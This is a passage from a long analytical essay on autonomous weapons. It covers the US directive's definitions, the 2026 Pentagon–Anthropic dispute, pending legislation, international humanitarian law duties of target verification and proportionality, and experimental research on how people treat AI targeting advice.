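The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to stop, or get more input from an operator before continuing, if they cannot complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the intentions of their commander and operator. On the most natural reading, the swarm should contact an operator when the formation dissolves, and stop the attack if the enemy is jamming the link.

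Many officers would find it intolerable for a rule to end an attack when the tanks scatter, because sensible crews scatter when drones approach and the rule would reward them for it. Armies may still build a swarm that hunts scattered tanks, as long as they classify it as autonomous and put it through the review that the directive sets for such weapons. The rule prevents only a brigade from hunting targets by type under the lighter procedure meant for weapons whose targets a person has chosen.

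Fixed targets cause much less difficulty because they can't move while a drone is on its way. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine sent small drones against airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could then identify and prioritise targets and finish the attack even if they lost the radio signal.

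### "Any lawful use"

These definitions became part of a public dispute in 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to require companies supplying AI models to accept their deployment for "any lawful use". The order implied that the department would reconsider restraints it had previously accepted. Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth's AI strategy memo of the same date, which states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

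Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, had safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. It rejected contract changes that would have removed them. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

The Pentagon set its limit at what was lawful. American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so using one that had passed its legal and senior reviews would be as lawful as any other permitted use. Anthropic excluded fully autonomous weapons whether or not they were lawful.

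How many weapons lay between the two lines is hard to say, because "fully autonomous" is not a term in the directive. The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" for weapons with the human out of the loop, and contrasts them with supervised ones. In the directive, however, supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon. Gubrud's definition is wider than either. A ban would catch different weapons under each:

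| What "fully autonomous" could mean | Supervised Phalanx | Harpy | Missile sent after one particular ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the directive's definition of autonomous | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Meets it, and nobody supervises the weapon | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Completes its attack with no further human intervention | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The statement to NOTUS suggests a fourth reading, under which the ban would cover no weapons. If a human is in the loop whenever the chain of command authorises an attack, the Pentagon has no fully autonomous weapons and never will. A company and a ministry could therefore agree to the same wording but disagree about every weapon it was meant to cover.

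A contract term about weapons would also leave out much of what a language model is likely to do in a war. Scale AI, another American company, describes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out a series of steps and offer commanders courses of action. According to Just Security, it is unclear which of the Pentagon's classes this falls into. Software that only proposes a list of targets falls into none of them, because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons.

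### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that.

The memorandum gives no instruction about target selection and does not use the phrase "human judgment". The update has to respect the chain of command and fit four general policies. One calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a second round of senior approval could easily look like such a barrier. Another requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. Taken literally, this is stricter than the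 present directive, since nobody can monitor or correct a munition that has no radio link, but officials would probably interpret it more loosely.

The memorandum also reflects the Anthropic dispute. It requires contracts or other means to prevent companies from blocking, disabling or secretly altering any AI system on which American forces depend. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

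A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and former Marine, sent Hegseth six questions with a deadline of 26 June. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether enemies might provoke accidents so that allies would withdraw the use of their bases and airspace. These are sensible questions, and a careless rewrite could seriously harm the military. But he did not ask what an operator must do to select a target, so the Pentagon could answer all six questions in full and still loosen the definition of a specific target group.

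Horowitz is less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, and that the 2023 version was written to adapt to new technology. He thinks Congress should take this opportunity to write the human's central role in decisions about force into law. His trust is reasonable when it comes to machine error, because no army wants a missile that misses. It is less reassuring about who chose the target, since a weapon can be extremely reliable while searching for targets by type.

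As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued the update. It may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without publishing it. The Pentagon cleared the 2023 directive for public release, but the memorandum also ordered a classified annex. A law from the 2024 budget year requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the public. Until a new text appears, the 2023 definitions are the ones to go by.

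The Pentagon has meanwhile gone ahead with its plans for the weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems on 30 September. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operational capability.

The US military may also be changing how it chooses targets. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, relays a Western press report about an internal Pentagon document. According to this account, the military has revised its targeting doctrine. Humans initiate actions under the current rules, but the revision describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly said that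 the changes followed years of study. The account deserves caution because it is second-hand and the outlet has a clear interest in the subject. If it is accurate, the revision could matter as much as the directive, because doctrine governs the earlier stages at which people now develop and validate each target.

### What Congress might require

Several members of Congress have tried to settle the question by law. On 4 June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would set requirements for human judgement when autonomous weapons use force. He then had a provision on human authority over lethal force added to the annual defence bill, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

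The Senate committee's version of that bill, which Liang describes, would write the directive's review process into law. The department can now amend its own directive and only has to tell Congress afterwards, but a statute would bind it until Congress voted to change it. Covered weapons would have to allow supervision, have a way to be stopped, include a fail-safe that enables manual control, give their controllers enough data to monitor them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The military would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

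These requirements go further than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but they mostly describe equipment. A weapon could have all those features while its operator approved only the category "hostile vehicles" and then watched. NOTUS similarly complains that the bill does not set out what the human judgment would look like. A practical worry is that the office that would check the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

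The House Armed Services Committee's draft has a section called "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems". According to Liang, the section would require the Pentagon to revise its own policy with many of the same issues in mind, but it is less specific and leaves more to the department's discretion.

On 14 July, a vote to take up the Senate version of the bill failed, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published a negotiated text on 8 December, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers released separate versions that day. The bill will not bind the Pentagon until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes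 law.

The duty to keep records of target selection would help most in the case of the scattered tanks. An investigator could use these records, which resemble the encrypted record Gubrud proposed, to work out why a drone had attacked a tank and perhaps whether that tank was one of the original ten. The investigator would still need a rule on whether the drone was allowed to attack an eleventh tank.

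## Can a person verify a target that the weapon has not yet found?

United States policy classifies a weapon by who selected the target, but IHL imposes a duty of target verification whatever the weapon's class. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one to take every feasible step to check that "the objectives to be attacked" are military objectives and that no rule protects them. The duty is also customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the treaty.

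Before a pilot bombs a bunker, staff can study the bunker. But when a crew launches a Harpy to search for radars that nobody has located, they have no particular radar to check until the weapon is already diving on one. So either people can verify a target before they know which object it is, or part of the duty to verify remains after launch, when the weapon may be the only thing able to perform it.

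### The ICRC's answer

The ICRC holds that machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an object is a military objective and whether attacking it would be lawful. An autonomous weapon by definition needs no human intervention after activation, so the ICRC concludes that people must make these legal assessments before activating it.

The ICRC counts the attack as starting when the weapon is activated, even if it strikes hours later. The precedent is the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which applies several rules about attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. When users activate the weapon, they must ensure that every strike it might make will be lawful, whatever triggers the strike, throughout the search area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. If they send a weapon after troop carriers, the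 ICRC regards the attack as indiscriminate if they should expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it too, or if they don't know what else could trigger it.

It is difficult, but people can sometimes verify a target before the weapon finds it, if they verify everything the weapon could strike. Suppose a crew has watched a valley for a week and knows that only four radars transmit there, all belonging to one enemy battery. Whichever radar the weapon finds, the crew has already checked it. The crew could not list every radar in a whole province, so it would have to predict that anything matching the weapon's target library will be a lawful target.

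### Two readings of "select"

Sari thinks activation is the wrong moment. He starts from the verbs "identify" and "select", whose meanings diplomats at the CCW talks have never settled. On the narrow reading, "identify" means to find out what something is, and "select" means only to choose to attack it. On the inclusive reading, "select" covers both.

Sari counts at least five meanings in the talks for the word "identify" alone. It can mean detecting that something is there, matching it to a stored profile, confirming that it is the particular target someone chose earlier, building the profile before launch, or deciding that the thing is legally a military objective.

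The narrow reading could create a loophole. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it identifies, selects and engages targets by itself, and "select" means giving final approval, then a weapon falls outside the definition when a person rubber-stamps whatever it proposes. Sari prefers the inclusive reading partly for this reason. The inclusive reading also fits the targeting cycle better, since staff gather information and make choices at every stage as they narrow down the candidates. With an autonomous weapon, people narrow the candidates down to a category, and the weapon then narrows that category down to one target.

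### Four parts of one duty

Sari divides verification in a similar way, into four parts:

- **Gathering information** about the possible target and the situation around it.
- **Judging reliability**, which means deciding how far to trust that information.
- **Legal characterisation**, which means deciding whether the thing is a military objective that the attacker may lawfully strike.
- **Individuation**, which means confirming that the thing about to be struck is the one that the information and the legal judgement are about.

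Identifying the individual target matters because the duty to verify concerns the actual thing attacked. A commander's decision that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object a sensor has detected is a launcher and not a lorry. Sari finds support for this in the treaty's phrase "the objectives to be attacked" and in national manuals such as Norway's, which requires attackers to locate "the right person" in a planned attack on a person. In the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the defence could not rely on a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

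The duty also continues until the attack. Britain's manual tells commanders to keep reviewing their target lists, and the Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting something on an approved list does not fulfil the duty.

When operators activate a weapon that will find its own target, they can decide that a category of targets is lawful, but they can't single out a target that nobody has found. Sari concludes that they therefore cannot fully meet the duty to verify targets when they activate the weapon. The example of the valley with four known radars looks like a counterexample, but Sari would probably reply that the crew had already chosen a specific group of targets, so the weapon was not really selecting its own.

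### Who does what in two weapons

Sari works through two configurations modelled on real weapons to show how people and machines might share the duty. The first, based on the Harpy, searches for hostile radar signals and breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. The second is based on the SPICE-250 bomb. An operator normally assigns each bomb a particular target, but Sari imagines a version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown.

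| Part of the duty | Harpy type | SPICE-250 type |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the library of signals and choose the area. The weapon detects emissions. | People approve the profiles and choose the area. The weapon searches it with a camera. |
| Judging reliability | People set the confidence a match must reach. The weapon tests each emission against it. | People set the confidence. The weapon tests each object using visual features it has learned. |
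| Legal characterisation | People decide in advance that active hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets. | People decide in advance which categories are lawful targets and what belongs in them. |
| Individuation | The weapon settles on one emitter and dives at once. | The weapon ranks the objects it finds by criteria people have set, chooses one, tracks it and confirms the match before striking. |

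In the SPICE-250 type, the machine does more and identifies targets less directly, because it must rely on their appearance instead of the signal that defines the category. It must also track the right object from detection to strike. If its software could adjust its own profiles or thresholds, it would partly redefine the legal category instead of just applying it.

In both columns, people complete the legal characterisation before launch, which is the most doubtful part of the scheme. An object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time, and no library of signals contains that information. The ICRC points out that users cannot easily judge this advantage for an object that nobody has found. The difficulty is usually small for active air-defence radars, because a commander can tell a few hours ahead that destroying any of them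 would help.

It is much larger in the hypothetical case of the operator who approved "hostile vehicles". Nobody had decided whether three vehicles driving together were a lawful target. An engineer's rule classed them as hostile and the weapon acted on it, so software carried out the part of the duty that Sari's scheme assigns to people. His division of labour works only if the category is exact enough that membership nearly settles whether a target is lawful.

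### A radar on the roof

Proportionality comes after verification, because it concerns the civilian harm from attacking a lawful target. A Harpy-type weapon might find a hostile radar in a field or an identical one on the roof of a block of flats. Both give the same signal, so they match the weapon's library equally well, but a strike on the roof might kill dozens of people.

Sari argues that nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing the actual target and its surroundings. In his view, the proportionality rule therefore applies only after the weapon has chosen a target. He says the same of the duty to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and of the duty to attack the target that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar advantage.

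That leaves three ways to comply, each with a serious cost:

- The weapon can send what it has sensed to a person who makes the assessment, which slows the attack.
- The weapon can make the assessment itself. Sari reports near-universal agreement that AI systems lack the judgement for this, though the works he cites date from 2016 to 2024 and AI has improved a great deal since.
- The weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This requires less of the technology, but it would have to break off for civilian property too, such as a farmhouse next to a gun. A weapon that senses only radar signals couldn't do it at all, because it would not detect the flats.

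It makes sense to apply the rule against excessive harm twice, first at launch to what the commander can foresee, and again when the weapon detects a target. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) explain in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that planners must not decide to launch an attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm. A commander who sends the weapon over a crowded city can expect such harm before the weapon has found anything, so Sari goes too far in saying that the rule does not apply until the weapon has chosen. The rule applies again on detection because attackers must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

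When a commander assesses an attack at launch, the ICRC requires every possible strike to be proportionate, not just the average. Suppose a radar is equally likely to be in any of ten places, nine of them empty fields and the tenth a roof where a strike would kill 40 people. The average is four deaths, which a commander might accept for a valuable radar. But an actual strike would kill either 40 people or no one, so the commander must be able to justify the strike on the roof or else keep that building out of the search area.

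The ICRC allows a wider view of military advantage when strikes are part of the same assault. If several loitering weapons attack radars in an assault on an air-defence system, the commander may judge each strike's advantage by what it adds to the whole assault. Unrelated strikes must each be justified by their own advantage.

### Does this make such weapons unlawful?

Sari thinks the ICRC's premise has a consequence that the ICRC does not accept. If only people may make the legal assessments, and they cannot finish them until the weapon has found its target, then no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. Some lawyers accept this conclusion. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, for example, reach it by arguing that machines cannot exercise the discretion the law requires. The ICRC instead wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict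 the others.

The view that a target can be verified before the weapon finds it has a better defence than Sari allows, because verification is a duty of effort, not of result. The diplomats who negotiated Additional Protocol I rejected as unrealistic a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives, and agreed on "everything feasible" instead. If commanders have limited the area and time so tightly that anything the weapon strikes will almost certainly be lawful, they may have done everything feasible, even though they never saw the target. This defence fails if someone could have checked the target later.

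In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of his argument, Sari adds that the ICRC's position conflicts with its other commitments. The ICRC says that attackers must keep collecting and assessing information during an attack where feasible, and it quotes a warning against classifying objects as military objectives in advance. If the attack starts at activation, something must still assess information afterwards, and Sari says that the machine does this in a weapon that selects its own targets.

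This objection only partly succeeds. The ICRC makes a limited exception to the warning for objects that are military by nature, which are the only targets it would allow autonomous weapons to attack. It also wants a human supervisor who can intervene, and that person could do the later assessment. The objection does succeed against a munition that nobody can supervise, which the ICRC would permit if it could reliably destroy or disable itself.

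### May a machine perform part of a legal duty?

According to Sari, Article 57 places a duty on people but does not restrict the instruments they use to fulfil it. Several other lawyers agree, including Marco Sassòli, who writes that planners may be far from an attack in time and place if they set the robot's parameters and make sure it has the information to apply them. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* concludes that autonomous weapons would not violate the law if people could design and use them to comply with all the required precautions. It relies on rigorous weapons reviews to establish whether such compliance is possible.

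Others argue that some of these tasks are inherently human. Moyes argued in 2016 that programming a machine to identify and attack military objectives, without human legal judgement about each one, is "an abrogation of human agency with respect to the law". Damian Copeland (2025) points to words in the treaty, such as "recognise" and "doubt", that seem to imply a human mind. He argues that a state may therefore require people to perform or directly control those functions.

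Sari answers that a machine can apply the rule on doubt by holding fire whenever its confidence is too low. This works well for hostile radars, where a match is strong evidence that the target is lawful, but poorly for the armed man near the checkpoint. A weapon can detect his rifle with high confidence even when nobody knows whether he is a fighter.

Drawing on states' proposals and a 2022 workshop with 27 legal experts, Bruun and colleagues report that states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to support, inform and carry out aspects of the judgements the law requires. It also seems widely agreed that this reliance has limits, because people must remain accountable and some judgements depend on context that nobody can turn into technical indicators. Governments are further from agreeing on what those limits are.

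Every attack must be directed at a "specific military objective", but there is still disagreement about whether that can be a class of targets or must be a single target. Sari cites the phrase as evidence that the law is concerned with individual things, so this part of his case is weaker than it looks. If a class were enough, a crew could direct a single attack at "hostile radars in this province". The crew would still have to verify whatever the weapon struck, but a court would find it harder to call the launch indiscriminate.

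A machine can reasonably do the matching, as a sonar set does for a submarine crew. But nobody sees a Harpy's match before the weapon dives, so nobody can distrust it as a sonar operator can distrust a reading. Whoever launches the weapon must therefore decide in advance how far to trust its matches.

### When must a person check after detection?

Sari accepts that, all else being equal, the duty requires people to check a target after the weapon finds it if they could feasibly do so and would be more reliable than the machine. He rejects the view, which he associates with Daniele Amoroso's work, that the law requires human involvement in all circumstances. If a check would sacrifice far more military advantage than it added in protection, he would let the weapon perform all four parts of the duty, provided that it verified targets to the necessary standard and the military benefit outweighed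 the likely humanitarian harm.

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A person has no time to check a missile that is seconds away from a ship. A radar that transmits for half a minute may have stopped transmitting before anyone responds. A self-propelled gun parked under trees will often stay there long enough for someone to check an image of it.

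An army could make checks unfeasible through its choice of weapon. If it launches a munition with no radio link, it can truthfully say that nobody was able to check the target. The ICRC does not accept this excuse, because feasible precautions include those that another weapon would have allowed. If an available weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to use it. William Boothby, who is much more open to autonomous weapons than the ICRC, similarly writes that a commander should send a crewed mission if it can meet the verification duty and an autonomous one cannot.

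Both rules depend on what the commander has available, so an army that had bought only munitions without radio links would leave its commander little to choose from. Kimberley Trapp has argued that states must develop intelligence-gathering capabilities in line with their resources. Extending her argument to radio links would close much of this gap, though an enemy could still jam the links.

If a person had to approve every target after detection, the weapon would no longer be autonomous. The operator would be in much the same position as the user of a decision-support system, who still makes the final decision, as Wolf explains in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. The operator would at least have an actual target to verify. To assess the strike on the roof, they would need a picture of the building and some idea of who was inside, because a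 message reading "hostile radar, 96 per cent" would only repeat the weapon's own conclusion.

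## How can a human approval rule lose its force without being repealed?

A military could keep a rule that a person must approve every use of force and still, over some years, let its weapons choose nearly all their own targets. Nobody would have to break the rule or repeal it. Officers would go on giving approvals, but each approval would settle less about who or what the weapons hit. As an argument, the worry runs like this:

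1. The rule requires human approval but does not specify how much a single approval may cover.
2. How much it covers depends on things people can change while leaving the rule alone, such as the wording of the target category or the length of a mission.
3. War gives armies reasons to keep making such changes in the same direction.
4. Each change is small compared with the last one, and the existing checks let most of them through.
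5. So armies will end up with approvals that no longer decide what their weapons strike.

The first two premises are about the rule's text, so anyone can check them by reading it. They show only that the rule could lose its force. Showing that it will requires the third and fourth premises as well, which are claims about how armies behave.

### Six routes

The biggest change is for people to approve categories of target instead of individual strikes, because an army can do this and still say there is a "human in the loop." *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop means driving as a whole, but is on the loop, watching, if it means only speed control. An army can likewise define the loop as a whole operation and truthfully say that a human is in it. A policy that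 promised only a human in the loop would not trigger further review when an operator approved only a type of target. The American directive guards against this better than most policies, because such an operator has not selected a specific target group, and the weapon then normally needs senior review.

The wording of a category can also widen. "Tanks" becomes "armoured vehicles", then "military vehicles", then "vehicles supporting enemy forces", which includes a pickup that soldiers borrowed for a day. Under the directive, changing the first phrase directly to the last would surely be a substantial change that needs a new review, but each smaller step might not be. IHL prohibits attacks on the civilian vehicles that the last phrase includes, but it does not prohibit a category just because it is broader than an earlier one.

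Engineers can lower the match threshold without changing the wording of the order. A commander might approve "tanks" in spring, when the threshold is 0.9, and again in autumn, when it is 0.7. The test of substantial change also covers algorithms, but an engineer could reasonably regard the threshold as a setting rather than part of the algorithm, especially if testers had approved a range. The law's standards on doubt do apply, since a commander who must be reasonably certain of a target cannot rely on poor matches, but someone would have to tell the commander what the threshold was.

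The directive does little to stop one approval from covering more hours, more ground or more strikes. It limits time and area only to what the commander and operator intend, which could be a month and a whole province. IHL is stricter in principle, because in the ICRC's view users must ensure that every strike in that month will be lawful, but it sets no maximum.

Officials can also relabel a weapon as semi-autonomous or defensive. Suppose a navy sends an uncrewed boat to patrol just outside an enemy harbour, with a supervised gun that fires at any vessel that comes near. Officials could classify the gun as defending an uncrewed vessel, a use the directive exempts from senior review as long as the gun selects only equipment as targets. But the boat is in effect closing the harbour. An auditor could find the mistake in the written record that must explain each exemption, but the three senior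 officials would never have had to review the weapon.

Finally, people may go on approving every target, but too fast for the approval to mean much. In an illustration in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), people working in the traditional way identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or about 180 times as many. If a staff used to spend ten hours on each target and did not grow, it would now have a little over three minutes. The Cove describes Australian commanders who must answer for AI recommendations on a clock that "closes in ninety seconds", and adds that Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 does not yet define an operational standard. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that the list presented for approval may already leave out better options, including not striking at all.

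The American directive does not apply to these fast approvals, because software that only recommends targets is not a weapon. For this reason, Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target still applies, but it sets no minimum time for doing so.

### From missiles to people in five steps

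A hypothetical coastal base shows how the routes combine. Its one rule, which it never repeals, is that no weapon may use force without an officer's approval.

The rule starts to lose its force with a gun like Phalanx, which shoots down incoming missiles. The officer switches the gun to automatic when the radar shows a raid and switches it back when the raid ends.

Then the enemy begins sending cheap drones at all hours. Officers sometimes reach the switch late, so they add drones to the category and approve automatic fire for a 12-hour watch. The enemy next sends uncrewed boats full of explosives. The officers add fast boats approaching the base to the category and extend the approval to a day, although at night the sensors cannot always tell whether anyone is aboard.

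Shooting down drones costs more than launching them, so the base acquires loitering munitions to attack the trucks that launch them, up to 20 kilometres away. The enemy jams the radio links, so the commander approves a week of flights at a time. The enemy then replaces the trucks with people on foot, who dress like everyone else and carry drones in their backpacks. Staff cannot describe what these people look like, so they borrow a phrase from the rules of engagement, "persons showing hostile intent", and use it in a monthly order.

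| Step | What the category adds | One approval lasts | Strikes per day | Strikes per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incoming missiles | One raid | Varies | 2 |
| 2 | Drones | 12 hours | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | Fast boats approaching the base | 1 day | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | Trucks preparing to launch drones | 7 days | 16 | 112 |
| 5 | Persons showing hostile intent | 30 days | 20 | 600 |

At the last step, four of the 20 daily strikes are on people, so a single signature covers 120 such strikes.

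Strikes per approval grow almost entirely because each approval lasts longer. Between the second step and the fifth, daily strikes rise by two-thirds, while the duration of each approval increases 60-fold. If the commander renewed the last order every 12 hours, each approval would cover only ten strikes, but two of them would still be on people whom software had judged hostile. By contrast, a monthly approval for missiles and drones alone would cover 360 strikes, none of them aimed at people. A limit on strikes per approval would therefore restrict the amount of force but do little about a bad target category.

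An American base would not get through all five steps without senior officials noticing. The directive's exemption for defending staffed bases covers the missiles and probably most of the drones. It may also cover the boats, crewed or not, so a fisherman in a hurry could be killed even though no senior official had considered boats as targets. Munitions that hunt trucks 20 kilometres away are much harder to call base defence and would need the senior review or an urgent waiver. The last category would also need one or the other, and lawyers would probably reject it as a misuse of a self-defence rule.

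### When people review every target

The obvious remedy at the fifth step is to have an officer individually approve each of the four people a day. How much that would help depends on how reviewers treat a machine's advice. They may show automation bias, relying on the machine more than its reliability justifies, or algorithm aversion, rejecting its advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

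Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for automation bias and algorithm aversion among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, practised five times with feedback, and then classified ten more. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and parts of the aircraft were hidden. After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

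Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time when they had advice. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly on average, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

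Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Their main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8 per cent of cases and the public in 18 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

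Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, about the same as the public, and count this as algorithm aversion. The figure probably overstates the cadets' distrust. It is a share of 516 trials, roughly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who were right from the start and kept an answer the AI agreed with.

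A larger experiment used a replica of a real military targeting system. Its sample was 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who did the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was widest when the expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky complains that scholars have repeated the assumption that people rubber-stamp machine recommendations so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom.

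This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. However, being reluctant to approve targets does not necessarily make someone good at catching errors. An officer who rejected one in five AI-proposed targets at random would look averse to algorithms but would protect civilians no better than chance.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with a task close to the invented base's fifth step. In it, 81 Australian trainee officers controlled a simulated gun while watching clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. The trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and civilians in the area also carried weapons. In some clips, labels imitating AI software named the objects on the screen,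 sometimes wrongly. The labels had no detectable effect on what the trainees did.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with civilians. Participants saw eight pictures in about five seconds, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to recall which symbol had gone with one of the pictures. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67 per cent in the second, with 423. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. Holbrook and colleagues stress that they did not model the task on military procedure.

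Training may explain part of the contrast, but so may the chance to check the evidence. The cadets in the easier rounds and the Australian trainees had the evidence in front of them, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of it. If being able to check matters, vague categories are bad for human reviewers too. An officer can check the label "tank" by looking for a turret, but can't check "hostile vehicle" without knowing the software's criteria for "hostile". None of these experiments directly compared specific labels with vague ones.

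People may be open to influence whether their adviser is a robot or a human. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, and then choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Advice to minimise total deaths changed the choices of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. After the opposite advice, 28 of these 30 cadets changed their choices again. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their choices simply because they reconsidered.

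Over-trust can also come from the organisation. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and they suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Organisational pressure matters more to the erosion argument than individual psychology does, because even a careful officer will clear a queue when ordered to.

IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have left many alone, partly because they could not attack them all. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that software that finds targets much faster erodes this restraint without anyone breaking the law. Even flawless review would not prevent this effect. One remedy they discuss is to presume a software-assisted strike illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky says that this part of his work is theoretical,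 and that states in a bitter urban war might seek as much destruction without the software.

### Norms that grow out of use

Armies also learn what counts as enough control from the weapons they already operate. The political scientist Ingvild Bode distinguishes norms that governments debate in public from norms that form in practice, as militaries design, test and use weapons. Bode (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, summarises her and Tom Watts's study of 28 air defence systems with automated or autonomous features. They argue that decades of developing and using such systems have "incrementally diminished meaningful human control" in specific situations. In their view, a setup that lets the crew do little but watch becomes an example of acceptable control, and the next weapon only has to match it. The example could spread widely, since an estimated 89 states operate air defence systems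 (cited in Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control*, 2021).

In a 2023 post on the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts describe a similar shift in loitering munitions. The earliest, such as the Harpy, mainly targeted radars. Of the 24 types they examined, 14 have target profiles for people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. The current anti-personnel types can stay airborne for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. Most manufacturers say that an operator must approve each strike, but some of the munitions seem to have a latent ability to attack without that approval. For those, a change of orders or settings might be enough to remove the approval step.

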